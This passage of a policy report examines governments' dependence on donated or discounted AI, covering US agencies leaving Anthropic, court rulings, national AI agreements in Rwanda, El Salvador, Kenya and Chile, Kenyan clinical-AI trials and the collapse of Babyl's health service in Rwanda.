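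News reports disagreed about how long civilian agencies had to stop using Anthropic's products. PBS distinguished them from the Pentagon, while Washington Technology's *Agencies begin to shed Anthropic contracts following Trump’s directive* (2026) reported a six-month phase-out for the whole government. Several agencies did not wait. The Department of Health and Human Services, which had accepted the $1 offer, shut off access. By Monday 2 March, the State Department had moved its internal chatbot, StateChat, to OpenAI's GPT-4.1, according to *US govt agencies move to cease Anthropic use after recent dispute*, a Reuters report reprinted in Daily Sabah. GPT-4.1 was nearly a year old by then, so the quick switch may have reduced quality. The Federal Housing Finance Agency and the mortgage companies Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac also ended their use.

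This is the closest thing to a government leaving near-free AI, and it lasted only four weeks. On 26 March a federal court in California suspended the president's order, and the GSA restored Anthropic's products to their earlier status. That was long enough to show that a department can quickly replace a chatbot when others are available at almost no cost, but too short to show how much work staff lost or whether they would have settled for the substitute. It is also unclear how many agencies had taken up the $1 offer. According to Circlo, a site that summarises news reports, some agencies were deliberately slow to comply because they expected a settlement.

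Agencies also had to find out where they were using Claude. According to FedScoop, the Department of Veterans Affairs used it to review possible security incidents through an Andesite AI product that ran on Amazon's cloud. An official who looked only for contracts with Anthropic would have missed this use. If a ministry has no inventory of its AI systems, it may not know which company's model a contractor's product uses.

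### How the Pentagon left

The Pentagon took longer to stop using Claude, but it was paying for the model, so its case is weaker evidence about donated AI. Besides drafting text, Claude sorted and analysed intelligence in Maven, a data platform run by Palantir. Users warned in March that replacing Claude could take 18 months. Scientific American's *How exactly does the Pentagon evict Claude?* explained that technicians could swap one model for another on a classified network in minutes, but that the people who relied on it would need much longer to adjust.

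The department first had to find replacements, and on 1 May it signed agreements with seven companies, including OpenAI, Google and SpaceX, to run their AI systems on classified networks (Martin, 2026, *Pentagon inks deals with AI giants, but not Anthropic*). By July it had moved the deadline for leaving Anthropic to the end of September, but the Air Force's research laboratory was pressing its contractors to finish by 1 September (Breaking Defense, 2026, *Air Force pushing contractors to purge Anthropic by Sept. 1*).

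Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, said on 10 September that about 90% of the work had moved off Anthropic, and that Maven had moved months before. He called it a mistake to have relied on one model, whoever made it. *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) also reports his view that Maven's users preferred the newer ChatGPT and found xAI's Grok faster. *El Pentágono deja de utilizar las herramientas de IA de Anthropic* (BBC News Mundo, 2026) reports that the department had stopped using Anthropic's tools by early October. The move took about seven months, one more than planned and far fewer than users had feared.

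Nobody appears to have published what the change of model cost. Circlo mentions lost productivity and the expense of recertifying systems, but gives no amounts. Michael had led the dispute with Anthropic and had a strong reason to call the change a success. One anonymous official told Vincent that 20 minutes with Claude at home achieved as much as four hours on government systems. The official blamed this on missing features, such as agents and API access, so the comment is weak evidence about the change. An estimate would need the hours spent on rebuilding and approving each system, the cost of running two systems at once, and error rates before and after the change. The department could collect most of this from its contractors' invoices and its own tests.

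Anthropic did not obstruct the move. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said the company had discussed a "smooth transition" with the Pentagon in case the two failed to agree (Fortune, 2026). Kenya's eCitizen contract, by contrast, let the suppliers remove their systems when the contract was terminated.

### What the courts decided

Anthropic sued in two courts because the Pentagon had used two different laws against it. On 27 August 2026 Judge Rita Lin of the federal district court in Northern California ruled that the administration had unlawfully retaliated against the company for its public criticism, denied it proper notice and failed to follow the required procedure. She called the measures "illegal and baseless", according to FedScoop's *Trump administration attempts to punish, ban Anthropic were unlawful, judge rules* (2026). She noted that the government was discussing using Anthropic's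 newest model in sensitive work, although it had placed export controls on two of the company's models for a few weeks in June. Anthropic lost its separation of powers claim and its claims against some agencies that had done little or nothing to enforce the ban.

Lin's order permanently blocks the measures but leaves the Pentagon free to choose another supplier (Popular AI, 2026, *The Pentagon can stop buying Claude*). The administration was divided. Curi (2026) reported in *Top Pentagon official reaffirms Anthropic blacklist despite Lutnick comments* that a senior Pentagon official reaffirmed the blacklist within a week of the ruling, despite comments by Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick.

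On 25 September the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, ruled two to one for the Pentagon in the other case, which concerned a 2018 law on the security of government purchasing. The majority held that the department "reasonably feared" Anthropic might alter Claude to stop it from performing certain military tasks (Huamani, 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*). The Pentagon can therefore keep Claude out of its systems and its contractors' defence work, while Lin's order protects the company against the wider ban. Anthropic said it was considering further review.

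The two courts disagreed about whether Anthropic was likely to interfere with its model, but neither denied that a supplier that controls a model's design can change how the model behaves. Every government that uses a proprietary model depends on its supplier in this way, whatever it pays.

### Protections a small ministry would lack

Having other suppliers to choose from helped the civilian agencies most. The State Department could change models over a weekend because OpenAI was already available to it. The Pentagon had only one model on its classified networks and needed seven months to change, even though both departments belong to the same government, with the same laws and budget. A ministry that has accepted one company's AI and integrated it into its systems is closer to the Pentagon's position in March 2026. It can improve that position cheaply by keeping an account with a second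 supplier, if its security rules allow both.

It also helped that the AI offers ended after a year or so, because agencies had to decide again by a set date and the GSA had reason to negotiate before then. A free agreement without an end date may continue until the supplier decides to charge. But a deadline is useful only if someone has prepared for it. Microsoft's free period was also short, and the agencies that accepted it spent that time installing the software.

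Large US federal departments also have an inspector general who can check these arrangements, an independent auditor with a legal right to see the department's records. Kenya's auditor-general has comparable independence, but her staff could not get access to eCitizen. The American checks are vulnerable too. Trump dismissed more than a dozen inspectors general in January 2025. ProPublica also reported that, according to former employees, cuts had reduced FedRAMP, the programme that reviews the security of cloud services for federal agencies, to little more than a rubber stamp. The GSA defended the programme and said its oversight had become stronger.

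Even a well-run small ministry lacks the bargaining power that the federal government gets from its size. If 2,000 officials each had a $15 monthly licence, they would bring in $360,000 a year, which the supplier would hardly miss. Several governments that bought together would have more influence. But a small ministry may find it easier to leave. It has no classified networks to recertify, and if its staff use the AI only for drafting and translation, it could probably change supplier as fast as the State Department did.

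## Rwanda and El Salvador: two national agreements with AI companies

Rwanda and El Salvador plan to use AI for much more than drafting and translation. In February 2026 Rwanda signed a three-year memorandum of understanding with Anthropic that covers health care, schools and the people who write the government's software. Two months earlier El Salvador agreed to bring Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, into more than 5,000 public schools. Neither agreement has come up for renewal, so nobody knows yet what either government will pay or how hard it would be to leave. But the material the parties have published gives some idea of how well each government could audit, contest or replace the AI it has accepted.

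Similar offers are spreading in education. Singer (2026) reported in the New York Times that Microsoft had promised AI tools and training to over 200,000 teachers and students in the United Arab Emirates. A financial services company in Kazakhstan arranged ChatGPT Edu, OpenAI's product for schools and universities, for 165,000 educators.

### Rwanda's agreements with ALX and Anthropic

Rwanda's arrangement began in November 2025, when the government, Anthropic and ALX, an African company that trains people for technology jobs, announced a pilot in the public education system. ALX's tutor, Chidi, runs on Claude and answers learners with guiding questions instead of solutions. *ALX, Anthropic, and The Government of Rwanda Launch Landmark AI Learning Initiative*, from Rwanda's Ministry of Education, describes a course for up to 2,000 educators and a small group of civil servants. Those who finish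 it get a year of free access to Claude, and government programmers get Claude Code, a tool that writes and edits software. Anthropic pays for the use of its models and ALX provides the training. The government contributes policy guidance and access to schools, and has no financial commitments.

A working group of the three partners will record lessons from the pilot to inform Rwanda's national policy on AI in education. Through the group, officials can regularly raise faults with the supplier, but the supplier can also help shape the policy that will apply to its own product.

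Joseph Nsengimana, the education minister, said the government would judge the pilot by "measurable improvements" and expand what worked. The three partners reported first-year results at the end of November 2026 (Whitehead, 2026, *ALX, Anthropic and Rwanda Report First-Year Results of AI Learning Partnership*). Since Anthropic is one of the three, the report is not an independent audit. The ministry could get one fairly cheaply by asking a Rwandan university to compare the lessons of teachers who took the course with those of teachers still waiting for a place.

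The ministry will soon need such a comparison, because each licence lasts only a year. A teacher who finished the course in early 2026 will lose free access in early 2027 unless Anthropic extends the offer or someone pays. If a licence costs $20 a month with no discount, a year for all 2,000 educators would cost $480,000. The ministry could reduce that by paying only for teachers who use Claude regularly, if it can identify them.

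The February agreement covers health and government software development as well as the school programme. Anthropic promised to support the Ministry of Health's plan to eliminate cervical cancer and its efforts to reduce malaria and maternal deaths. Developer teams across the government get Claude, Claude Code, hands-on training and API credits, but Anthropic did not publish the number of credits. The school programme now includes the 2,000 licences, AI training for public servants and a Claude-powered tutor in eight African countries. Rwanda's Ministry of ICT and Innovation described the same three areas in *Government of Rwanda and Anthropic strengthen partnership* but did not mention the credits or the number of licences.

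### OpenAI and the Gates Foundation in Rwandan health care

Rwanda's health ministry also has an offer from OpenAI, Anthropic's main American competitor. Horizon1000, a $50 million programme run by OpenAI and the Gates Foundation, reportedly aims to reach 1,000 clinics by 2028. Bill Gates visited Kigali in July 2026, some months after the two organisations announced their partnership, according to allAfrica's *Rwanda* (2026). Spread evenly, the money would come to $50,000 per clinic. Its usefulness to a clinic depends on how much arrives as cash, which the clinic could spend on computers or nurses, and how much as OpenAI's services.

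Rwanda has some capacity of its own in this field. Its National Health Intelligence Centre, which opened in April 2025, uses real-time health data and AI to improve services, allAfrica reported. The centre is a natural place to put people who test donated systems, although judging a chatbot's medical advice takes different skills from running a dashboard.

Rwandan researchers have started on the second task. *Assessing the potential utility of large language models* (Menon, Shimelash and colleagues, 2025) describes a planned study that would record conversations between patients and community health workers in two districts to find out whether language models could help. The team includes staff from the Rwanda Biomedical Center, a state health agency, and from a Rwandan language technology company, so Rwanda may have a better chance of auditing health AI than its general shortage of specialists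 suggests.

### What the announcements leave out

Neither the company nor the ministry described any rules on data, prices after the credits run out, the retirement of models, independent testing or leaving the agreement. Devex's *Is Anthropic building Rwanda’s AI future — or its dependence?* reported that the details of the agreement had not been shared. The agreement may cover some of these matters, since press releases seldom do. But a Rwandan parliamentarian or journalist who relied on the announcements would have nothing specific to hold either side to.

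The lack of data rules matters most in health. A model that helps officials plan a malaria campaign needs only district totals, which identify nobody, while one that reminds women about cervical screening needs their names, ages and test results. Rwanda's data protection law applies in both cases, but the public cannot tell which kind of use the ministry intends.

A less familiar problem is that AI companies regularly withdraw old models. A ministry then has to adjust and retest its prompts, as it would after changing supplier, and this is likely to happen more than once over three years. Six months' notice would give a small team time to adapt, while four weeks might force it to switch a service off or run it untested. Rwanda lost a supplier altogether in 2023, when Babyl, a popular digital health service, closed after its British parent company failed.

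The government can run a basic audit of Claude's answers without Anthropic's permission, but it would need the company's help to find out whether a change in the model caused a sudden drop in quality.

### How a non-binding agreement could create dependence

Javaid Iqbal Sofi, a policy researcher at Virginia Tech, has made the fullest public case against these arrangements. Sofi (2026), in *Anthropic is Becoming the Backbone of Rwanda's Government. But Who is Accountable?*, accepts that the memorandum is not binding, but argues that the systems Rwanda builds under it will make the country dependent on Anthropic anyway. Programmers learn Claude Code while the credits last, and health officials plan their work around one company's model. Each decision is reasonable by itself, but together they make a private company part of how the state operates before anyone has settled what that company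 owes the state. If Anthropic later raises its prices or withdraws a model, Rwanda will have no binding commitment to rely on.

Sofi compares this with Huawei, the Chinese equipment maker, which built about 70% of Africa's 4G network. Some governments now find its equipment too expensive and too politically difficult to replace. The comparison only partly fits, because replacing a mobile network means buying new radio equipment for thousands of masts, while leaving Claude means rewriting software and retraining staff, which is much cheaper. In both cases, governments made the choice piece by piece, and nobody added up the cost of reversing it.

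He also objects that no outside body had to review the agreement. When a drug company runs a trial with a health ministry, an ethics board protects the patients, who are not parties to the contract, but no equivalent board reviews an AI partnership. Rwanda's data protection authority could investigate how ministries handle personal data, but only after the signing, and it would have no authority over prices.

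Ayantola Alayande, a researcher at the Global Center on AI Governance, told Devex that the announcement was about adoption more than local capacity, and that partnership was "a nice way to put market capture". He is right about adoption, since the benefits Anthropic listed are mostly access to its own products and training in how to use them. But "capture" may be too strong for a country that has also accepted offers from Anthropic's competitors.

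The government's dependence on Anthropic will vary with what ministries build, and there is little evidence of that yet. Sofi writes that health workflows are already taking shape around Anthropic's model, whereas the official announcements promise only support for the ministry's goals. When a programmer uses Claude Code to write a booking system, the result is ordinary software that keeps running if the ministry loses its Claude accounts. The ministry would need another coding tool to maintain it, and several companies sell one. By contrast, a service that sends every patient's question to Claude stops working when the account closes. The developers' part of the agreement therefore probably creates less dependence than Sofi fears, while the health part could create a good deal.

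### The case for Rwanda's choice

Sofi calls Rwanda's approach a calculated bet that early partnerships with big technology companies will make it the regional leader and bring in more investment. Rwanda is also spending on its own digital foundations through a $200 million project, which the World Bank and the Asian Infrastructure Investment Bank help to fund and which was more than half complete by March 2026. If the bet succeeds, the benefits would outweigh the cost of overpaying for some licences in 2029.

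Rwanda also has several suppliers. MIT RAISE's *In Rwanda, First Round of National Day of AI Training* describes a programme run with the Massachusetts Institute of Technology that trained 5,000 teachers in its first round, more than twice as many as the ALX pilot. A second supplier protects a ministry only if it can do the same job as the first, and a course for teachers cannot replace a clinical tool. In health, however, Anthropic and OpenAI have both offered to help, so an official unhappy with one could ask the other for a trial. The Gates Foundation, which also has a partnership with Anthropic, could encourage this by paying for clinical software that works with either company's models.

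Both sides have said that Rwanda should stay in control. Anthropic wrote of "local autonomy" over how the country introduces new technology, and the ministry wrote of "country ownership". Rwanda could not enforce these statements because they are aims rather than duties. Officials can still quote them to Anthropic in a disagreement, and a company that hopes to sign agreements with more African governments has some reason to listen.

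Neither announcement prevents Rwanda from using other models, but the credits still favour Claude, because a programmer who can start today with a free model will rarely fill in a purchase order to try another. A ministry could counter this by setting aside perhaps a few thousand dollars a year to test competing models on the same tasks.

Rwanda may even benefit from the agreement's loose form, because it can leave without paying compensation. Kenya's binding eCitizen contract, by contrast, gave the suppliers the right to remove their systems and an indemnity from the state. Anthropic's standard terms of service, which users must accept before they start, probably govern Rwandan accounts. A government without its own negotiated contract would find those terms more useful to read than the memorandum.

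### What an AI tool did in Nairobi's clinics

A health ministry would have good reason to accept some dependence if the tool made patients healthier. The best evidence comes from Penda Health, a private network of 16 primary care clinics in Nairobi. Clinical officers, who have three years of medical training and a year's internship, treat most of its patients. Penda built a tool called AI Consult into its electronic medical record. As the clinician types, the software sends the notes to a language model, which returns a green, yellow or red signal. A red signal warns of possible danger to the patient, and the clinician must acknowledge it before continuing.

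*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) compared 39,849 visits in 15 clinics, where about half of the 106 clinicians had a tool called AI Consult. Independent physicians then reviewed de-identified notes for mistakes. Clinicians with AI Consult made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors than those without it. The tool prevented one diagnostic error for every 18 visits and one treatment error for every 14.

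These figures imply that the physicians found a diagnostic error in about a third of visits conducted without the tool and a treatment error in more than half. Clinicians also seemed to learn from the tool, as the share of their visits that started with a red signal fell from 45% to 35% during the study. The effect was stronger after Penda began encouraging its staff to use the tool, which a free licence alone would not do.

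Seven of the paper's 18 authors worked for OpenAI, which made the model, and most of the others worked for Penda. A more important limit is that the physicians judged clinicians' notes, which can improve without any change in care, for example when the tool prompts a clinician to write down a question she had already asked. When Penda phoned patients afterwards, 3.8% of those in the AI group said they were not feeling better, compared with 4.3% in the other group, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

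A later trial, reported by Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026) in *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, measured patient outcomes. It randomly assigned 103 clinical officers to work with or without AI Consult and enrolled 9,691 patients between April and July 2025. Researchers from the Kenya Medical Research Institute's programme with the Wellcome Trust led the work, and their co-authors included Penda staff but nobody from OpenAI. Within 14 days, treatment had failed for 102 patients in the AI group (2.2%) and 94 in the control group (2.0%).

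Those raw percentages slightly favour the control group, but the two groups were spread unevenly across the clinics. In Kawangware, 329 patients saw a clinician with the tool and only 24 saw one without it. After adjusting for differences between clinics and clinicians, the researchers estimated that the tool cut the odds of failure by 23%. Their range ran from a 45% reduction to an 8% increase, so they could not rule out that the tool made no difference. Per 1,000 patients, that range is from 13 fewer failures to one more.

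The trial supports part of the earlier result, as reviewers of 2,000 visits again found better notes, diagnoses and treatment plans in the AI group. Most people who go to a primary care clinic get better within two weeks whatever the clinician does, so a tool can prevent many of the errors that reviewers find and still have little effect on the two-week recovery rate. The team estimated that it would need more than 100,000 patients to detect modest changes in hospital admissions and deaths. A national programme in 1,000 clinics could enrol that many in a few weeks.

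An expert panel reviewed 1,000 red alerts and judged 4.2% of the advice at least somewhat unsafe or inappropriate. The tool caused no serious harm in the trial. *Reasoning in Real World Clinical Care* (2026), a critical review, cites a less reassuring study of AI advice in 16 Kenyan primary care clinics. The advice matched local guidelines in 99% of cases, but harmful recommendations appeared in 7.8% of visits. Clinicians followed them at least partly in 59% of those visits, or about 46 of every 1,000 visits overall. Follow-up found that no patient came to harm as a result. Because clinicians do not catch every bad suggestion, a ministry cannot treat their oversight as a substitute for testing.

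### What Penda's experience means for Rwanda

Rwandan clinics see different patients, and many consultations take place in Kinyarwanda. *Benchmarking large language models and clinicians using locally generated primary healthcare vignettes* summarises a Rwandan test that compared leading models with local clinicians on written cases. The models scored 0.7 to 0.9 points higher on a five-point scale. Their scores fell by 0.2 to 0.3 points in Kinyarwanda but were still higher than the clinicians'. Written cases are easier than real patients, who forget or leave out details, and the Penda trial shows that much of an advantage can disappear before it affects patients' recovery.

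Penda's results also suggest that the model itself is cheap. It cost about four US cents per patient in the trial, while antibiotic spending was about 15 cents lower in the AI group. Penda's 16 clinics see just over 1,000 patients a day, or about 63 each. At that rate, 1,000 clinics would see about 23 million patients a year and use roughly $900,000 worth of AI. A health ministry or its donors could probably pay that if the free period ended.

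The work around the model costs more than the model itself. Penda had used electronic records since 2017 and had already run a simpler system of automatic reminders. It checked 100 cases by hand before trusting the first version of AI Consult. Staff used that version in only about 60% of visits, and Penda then redesigned it so that clinicians did not have to ask for help. A clinic with paper records and no quality team would have to do all this before it got similar results. Donors could fund this work.

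Penda also avoided depending on one supplier. AI Consult uses a general model with written instructions, so another company's model can replace it. Switching would still cost money, because Penda set the threshold for red signals by adding worked examples to those instructions, and its staff would have to check that a new model responded to them in the same way. If checking and retraining cost $2,000 a clinic, switching 1,000 clinics would cost $2 million. With two years left to run, a supplier that negotiated its own price could then charge up to $1.9 million a year for use worth $900,000 before switching became cheaper. A ministry that pays published API prices, as any small company can, would be much less exposed to such an increase.

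### El Salvador's agreement with xAI

xAI (2025) announced on 11 December 2025 that it would deploy Grok in more than 5,000 public schools over two years, with tutoring for over a million students that follows the national curriculum and adjusts to each child's pace. The company and the government will also develop teaching methods, datasets and guidelines together. President Nayib Bukele offered his country as "a testbed for innovation". The Spanish press release, which Dinero published as *El Salvador y xAI lanzan el primer modelo educativo del mundo*, adds a promise that the partners will set up frameworks for governance, audit and safety. xAI's English announcement does not mention audits.

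Neither version gives a price. Martínez (2026) reports in *Bukele anticipa “noticias fantásticas” sobre Grok en escuelas* that Jen Kha, a partner at the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, said in an interview that El Salvador had put Grok in its schools for free, and that Musk shared a post about it.

The datasets could be the most valuable part of the agreement, because a record of the mistakes thousands of children make in long division, and of which explanations correct them, would help any company build a better tutor. The partners have not published who will own these records, whether xAI may train its models on them or how they will protect the children who produced them. Replacing Grok will be easier if the state keeps a full copy in a form that other tutors can use, but it will get harder each school year if only xAI holds the data.

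El Salvador already works with other companies. Global Voices' *AI hype narrative reaches the public healthcare system in El Salvador* (2026) reports that the government signed an agreement with Google in 2023 on the digital transformation of public services, and that Google opened an office there the next year. Newsday reported that in November 2025 Bukele announced a health app, made with Google, that offers free online consultations in which AI assists the doctors. Schools use Grok and AI tools from two smaller suppliers, Kira Learning and I Hate Flying Bugs, according to El Salvador in English's *How El Salvador Is Using AI Tutors to Transform Public Education* (2026). The site's coverage is largely favourable to the government, but if this detail is right, a school that lost Grok might still have an AI tutor.

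### What was in the schools by late 2026

El Salvador began AI tutoring before its agreement with xAI. The programme started in ten schools in 2024 as part of a reform backed by the World Bank, and the government hopes to reach about 500,000 students (Estrategia & Negocios, *El Salvador lleva la IA a 1.000 escuelas para transformar el aprendizaje*, 2026). A pilot in 171 public schools followed. In September 2026, Bukele wrote that the programme had reached more than 1,000 schools and would reach every public school within 18 months (Minero, *Nayib Bukele asegura que escuelas con tutores de IA alcanzaron el nivel*, 2026).

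Bukele's 18 months end in March 2028, but xAI's announced two-year commitment ends in December 2027. Unless the two sides extend the agreement, the last schools will join after that commitment ends. His figure also counts schools in the wider programme, so it does not show how many use Grok.

He announced that 1,198 students from the 171 schools, tested in June 2026, had scored close to the 2022 German and Swedish averages in reading, mathematics and science. They took PISA for Schools, a test that allows comparison with the OECD's international PISA survey of 15-year-olds. The national scores were much lower. El Salvador in English's *El Salvador’s Ministry of Education Presents PISA 2025 Results* (2026) reports a national reading score of 366, up two points from 2022, and gains of three points in mathematics and 12 in science. Germany and Sweden had scored 480 and 487 in reading, so the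 pilot students were more than 110 points ahead of the national average in that subject.

AI tutors are unlikely to have produced a gap of that size in little over a year. A 20-point gain would be a large success for an education programme. Officials had chosen the schools for their internet connections, buildings, prepared teachers and willingness to take part, according to El Salvador in English's *Nayib Bukele* (2026). These schools may well have scored above average before the pilot. The sample also averages about seven students per school, so the result depends heavily on how the testers picked them.

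Grok's contribution is even harder to isolate, because the pilot had been running for months when xAI signed. Teacher attendance also rose in the pilot schools, which could have helped students by itself. According to El Salvador in English (2026), Bukele accepted that the data could not show the AI's effect and that measuring it would take a different experimental design. The World Bank also cautioned that the sample did not represent the national school system.

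Some 4,000 schools are still waiting to join, so the expansion gives the government a good opportunity to find out whether the programme works. The education ministry could draw lots to decide which of the schools with adequate connections join next, and a year later test students in those schools and in the ones not drawn. Giving some of the schools Kira Learning and others Grok would also show which tutor deserved a contract, and would strengthen the government's negotiating position when xAI's two years run out.

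### Who can object in El Salvador

Children are the most affected, and their parents and teachers would have to complain for them. Bukele's party holds 54 of the 60 seats in the legislature, and in 2021 its deputies replaced the judges of the country's constitutional court. So a parliamentary inquiry like Kenya's into eCitizen, or a court ruling like Colombia's on zero-rating, seems unlikely.

Academics and journalists openly criticise the programme. *La IA en la educación salvadoreña* (Enríquez, 2026), an essay by a scholar at the Jesuit university in San Salvador, argues that the government's messages dwell on modernisation and rarely deal with data protection, dependence on private platforms or how anyone will evaluate the tutors. The essay analyses official communication, so it does not show what happens in schools. Public criticism can have some effect. After doubts spread about the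 test results, Bukele said the results came from a pilot and were not a national average (Carranza, 2026, *Bukele sale al paso de críticas y defiende la reforma educativa*).

The World Bank has more power to object than any critic in the country. In March 2026 it approved a $501 million loan for digital learning in grades 2 to 11, its first there to release money only as the ministry meets agreed targets. The World Bank (2026) lists progress in learning, stronger institutions and effective use of technology as the results it will pay for. The loan also covers student assessments, which gives the ministry a reason to measure what pupils learn. But if the Bank pays partly for use, the ministry will lose money by switching off a tutor that it finds doesn't help, unless replacing it with something better also counts.

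### Countries that blocked Grok

In January 2026, while El Salvador was preparing to give Grok to its pupils, Indonesia, Malaysia and the Philippines blocked the chatbot. People were using its image editor on X, Musk's social network, to make sexualised pictures of real people. X then restricted the editing of pictures of real people and gave assurances about further safeguards, and all three countries restored access within weeks.

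The blocks worked quickly for much the same reasons as India's ban on Free Basics. Regulators could order internet providers to act, no public office relied on the service, and the company was losing users every day the block lasted. The three governments got one feature changed and received some promises, but they do not appear to have won any right to test the model or inspect its records. X might have changed the feature anyway, because regulators in Europe and the United States were also pressing it.

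*'Grok' Chatbot Is Bad for Kids, Review Finds* (Klein, 2026) reported that on 27 January the non-profit Common Sense Media rated Grok among the worst chatbots it had reviewed and unsafe for children and teenagers. In 2025 xAI had removed posts in which Grok praised Adolf Hitler. The reviewers examined the public chatbot, and a tutor that follows the curriculum may behave quite differently. El Salvador could still use Common Sense Media's method. A few teachers could pose as 12-year-olds for a week, ask the classroom version about history, sex and self-harm, and publish its answers.

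El Salvador could make the same demands as Indonesia, but a block would be awkward if it interrupted lessons in hundreds of schools. Musk and xAI present El Salvador as the first country with nationwide AI tutoring, so a threat to end the programme would embarrass the company. This gives the government more leverage than most small customers have. But Bukele has also tied his own reputation to the programme, so he would find the threat hard to make.

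### Kenya, Chile and the disclosed terms

The agreements that Kenya and Chile signed later in 2026 promise much less. Kenya's joint declaration with Anthropic covers AI skills, research, safety and public-sector uses (Nyambura, *Kenya signs AI deal with Claude to boost public-sector skills*). The two sides signed it days after Anthropic named Kenya in its threat report (Whitehead, 2026, *Kenya Signs Responsible AI Declaration With Anthropic*). An AI company can see how people in a country misuse its model, but the country's police and regulators usually cannot. If the promised cooperation on safety includes sharing such information, Kenya will get information it could not easily buy.

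Chile's memorandum with OpenAI specifies no investment or purchases. *OpenAI for Chile aims to train civil servants and back startups* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the two sides will explore using AI in the science ministry's paperwork, and that a joint team will write the first work plan. A US Commerce Department programme that promotes American AI exports supports the agreement, so Chile has good reason to treat it as the start of a sales process. Chile already has its own AI plan, with 177 actions across 14 ministries, and can check whether OpenAI's proposals fit it.

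The table lists what the parties to each agreement have disclosed. "Not disclosed" means that the public announcements contain no such term, though the signed documents may.

| Agreement | What the company provides | Cost to the state | Data | Audit and evaluation | Later prices, model retirement and exit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rwanda with ALX and Anthropic, November 2025 | A course for up to 2,000 educators, then a year of Claude for those who finish | None | Minister promised privacy safeguards, without details | Ministry to judge measurable improvements; joint working group | Partners to explore expansion together |
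| Rwanda with Anthropic, February 2026 | Three years of support for health, government developers and education, with credits and training | Not disclosed | Not disclosed | Not disclosed | Not disclosed |
| El Salvador with xAI, December 2025 | Grok tutoring for over a million students in more than 5,000 schools over two years | No published price; an investor described it as free | Jointly made datasets; ownership not disclosed | Audit framework promised in the Spanish release | Not disclosed |
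| Kenya with Anthropic, September 2026 | Cooperation on skills, research, safety and public services | No money committed | Kenyan law governs government data | Recognises a need for more capacity to evaluate AI | Left to later programmes |
| Chile with OpenAI, November 2026 | Help with training civil servants, paperwork and startups | No commitment to buy | Left to later talks | Joint team to set goals | Left to later talks |

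## When the supplier stops: Babyl in Rwanda and the June 2026 suspension

Rwanda, El Salvador, Kenya and Chile have not published what would happen if their AI supplier stopped its service. A government that decides to change supplier can usually keep the old system running until the new one works. It loses that option when the supplier goes bankrupt, changes its plans for the product, or is ordered by its own government to cut customers off. A bankrupt company seldom comes back, though its troubles are often visible months ahead. A supplier that changes its plans usually gives some notice. A government's order can take effect within hours, and the government may lift it a few weeks later.

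Rwanda lost a national health service in 2023 because of a bankruptcy. In June 2026, a US government order cut off customers everywhere from two AI models.

### A telephone service for a fifth of the country

Babylon Health, a British company that sold remote medical consultations and symptom-checking software, started its Rwandan subsidiary, Babyl, in 2016. Patients registered and booked through text menus that worked on any mobile phone, and a nurse or doctor called them back. Patients received prescriptions and laboratory orders as text-message codes, which they took to a pharmacy or health centre. In December 2020, Babylon announced a Gates Foundation grant to equip public health centres with software that sorts patients by urgency, though nurses and doctors still carried out the consultations (Babylon, 2020).

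Rwanda's government signed a ten-year partnership with Babyl in March 2020, and members of the main public insurance schemes could use the service. Transform Health's *Digital-First Integrated Care* describes how the government connected its systems to the service. For example, the national identity agency let people register with an identity number on a shared phone, and registrations by women then rose by 64%.

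Babyl was subsidised rather than donated. The community health insurance scheme was to pay for appointments, as Postelnicu reported in *Babylon inks 10-year partnership with Rwandan government*, and patients paid a share. The Gates Foundation contributed $2.2 million, according to Telecare Aware's *Babylon Health files for US Chapter 7 bankruptcy, winding down Babyl Rwanda*. The case resembles donated AI because a foreign company, with help from a foreign funder, ran a service that the state had come to rely on. The Gates Foundation is now paying for part of Horizon1000.

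By 2023 Babyl had 2.4 to 2.8 million registered users, depending on the source, or about a fifth of Rwanda's population. It handled up to 4,000 consultations a day. Humuza (2026), in *Digital Primary Health in Rwanda*, reports that it reached 450 of the country's 510 primary health facilities.

Babyl provided good care. For *The Medium Matters* (2025), Steiny Wellsjo, Gertler and colleagues sent actors trained to report identical made-up symptoms to 81 health facilities and to Babyl's phone line, for a total of 2,532 visits. Actors who described a respiratory infection were almost 30 percentage points more likely to get correct treatment by phone, and those who described malaria did equally well either way. Phone patients waited over an hour less and paid about 20% less for malaria care and 40% less for a respiratory infection. Clinicians often gave in to requests for unnecessary antibiotics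 face to face, but not by phone. These results make poor care an unlikely reason for Babyl stopping in Rwanda. They aren't evidence about medical AI, because the study compared human clinicians in two settings.

### August and September 2023

Babylon lost $221 million in 2022 on revenue of $1.1 billion, and the New York Stock Exchange suspended trading in its shares at the end of June 2023. A rescue merger collapsed on 7 August. That day the company told its staff by email that it would begin to wind down Babyl while it looked for "a new home" for the business. Two days later two of its US subsidiaries filed for bankruptcy.

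Rwanda's health minister, Sabin Nsanzimana, met the head of Babyl on 7 August to draw up a contingency plan, according to The EastAfrican's *UK firm Babylon's woes impact Rwandan healthcare* (2023). Two weeks later Babyl said consultations were continuing six days a week and it was talking to investors. But a former employee quoted by allAfrica said the company stopped work around 7 September and staff had been out of work since. Babyl had employed more than 600 people. The partnership was meant to last ten years and ended after three and a half.

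The ministry therefore had about a month between the email and the end of the service. If it had started planning when trading in the shares stopped, it would have had more than two months. A contract would not have helped much by then. A court in Jersey appointed liquidators for the parent company in February 2024, according to the Government of Jersey's *Babylon Holdings Limited in liquidation* (2024). Babylon had hundreds of creditors, and lenders with a claim on its assets would be paid first, so any claim by Rwanda for the remaining six and a half years would probably have been worth very little.

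The ministry told patients to go to their nearest health facility. If Babyl's 4,000 daily consultations had spread evenly over its 450 partner facilities, each would have seen about nine more patients a day, which most could probably absorb. Patients were affected more than clinics. People in rural areas had been saving 2,000 to 3,000 francs ($1.90 to $2.86) on each trip they avoided, according to Humuza, and now had to travel and queue again. Vota (2025), in *Babyl Paradox*, wrote that a fifth of the population lost access "overnight". That overstates the loss, since many registered users had never had a consultation and the clinics stayed open, but he is right that decisions in London ended a service that worked.

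### Who kept the records

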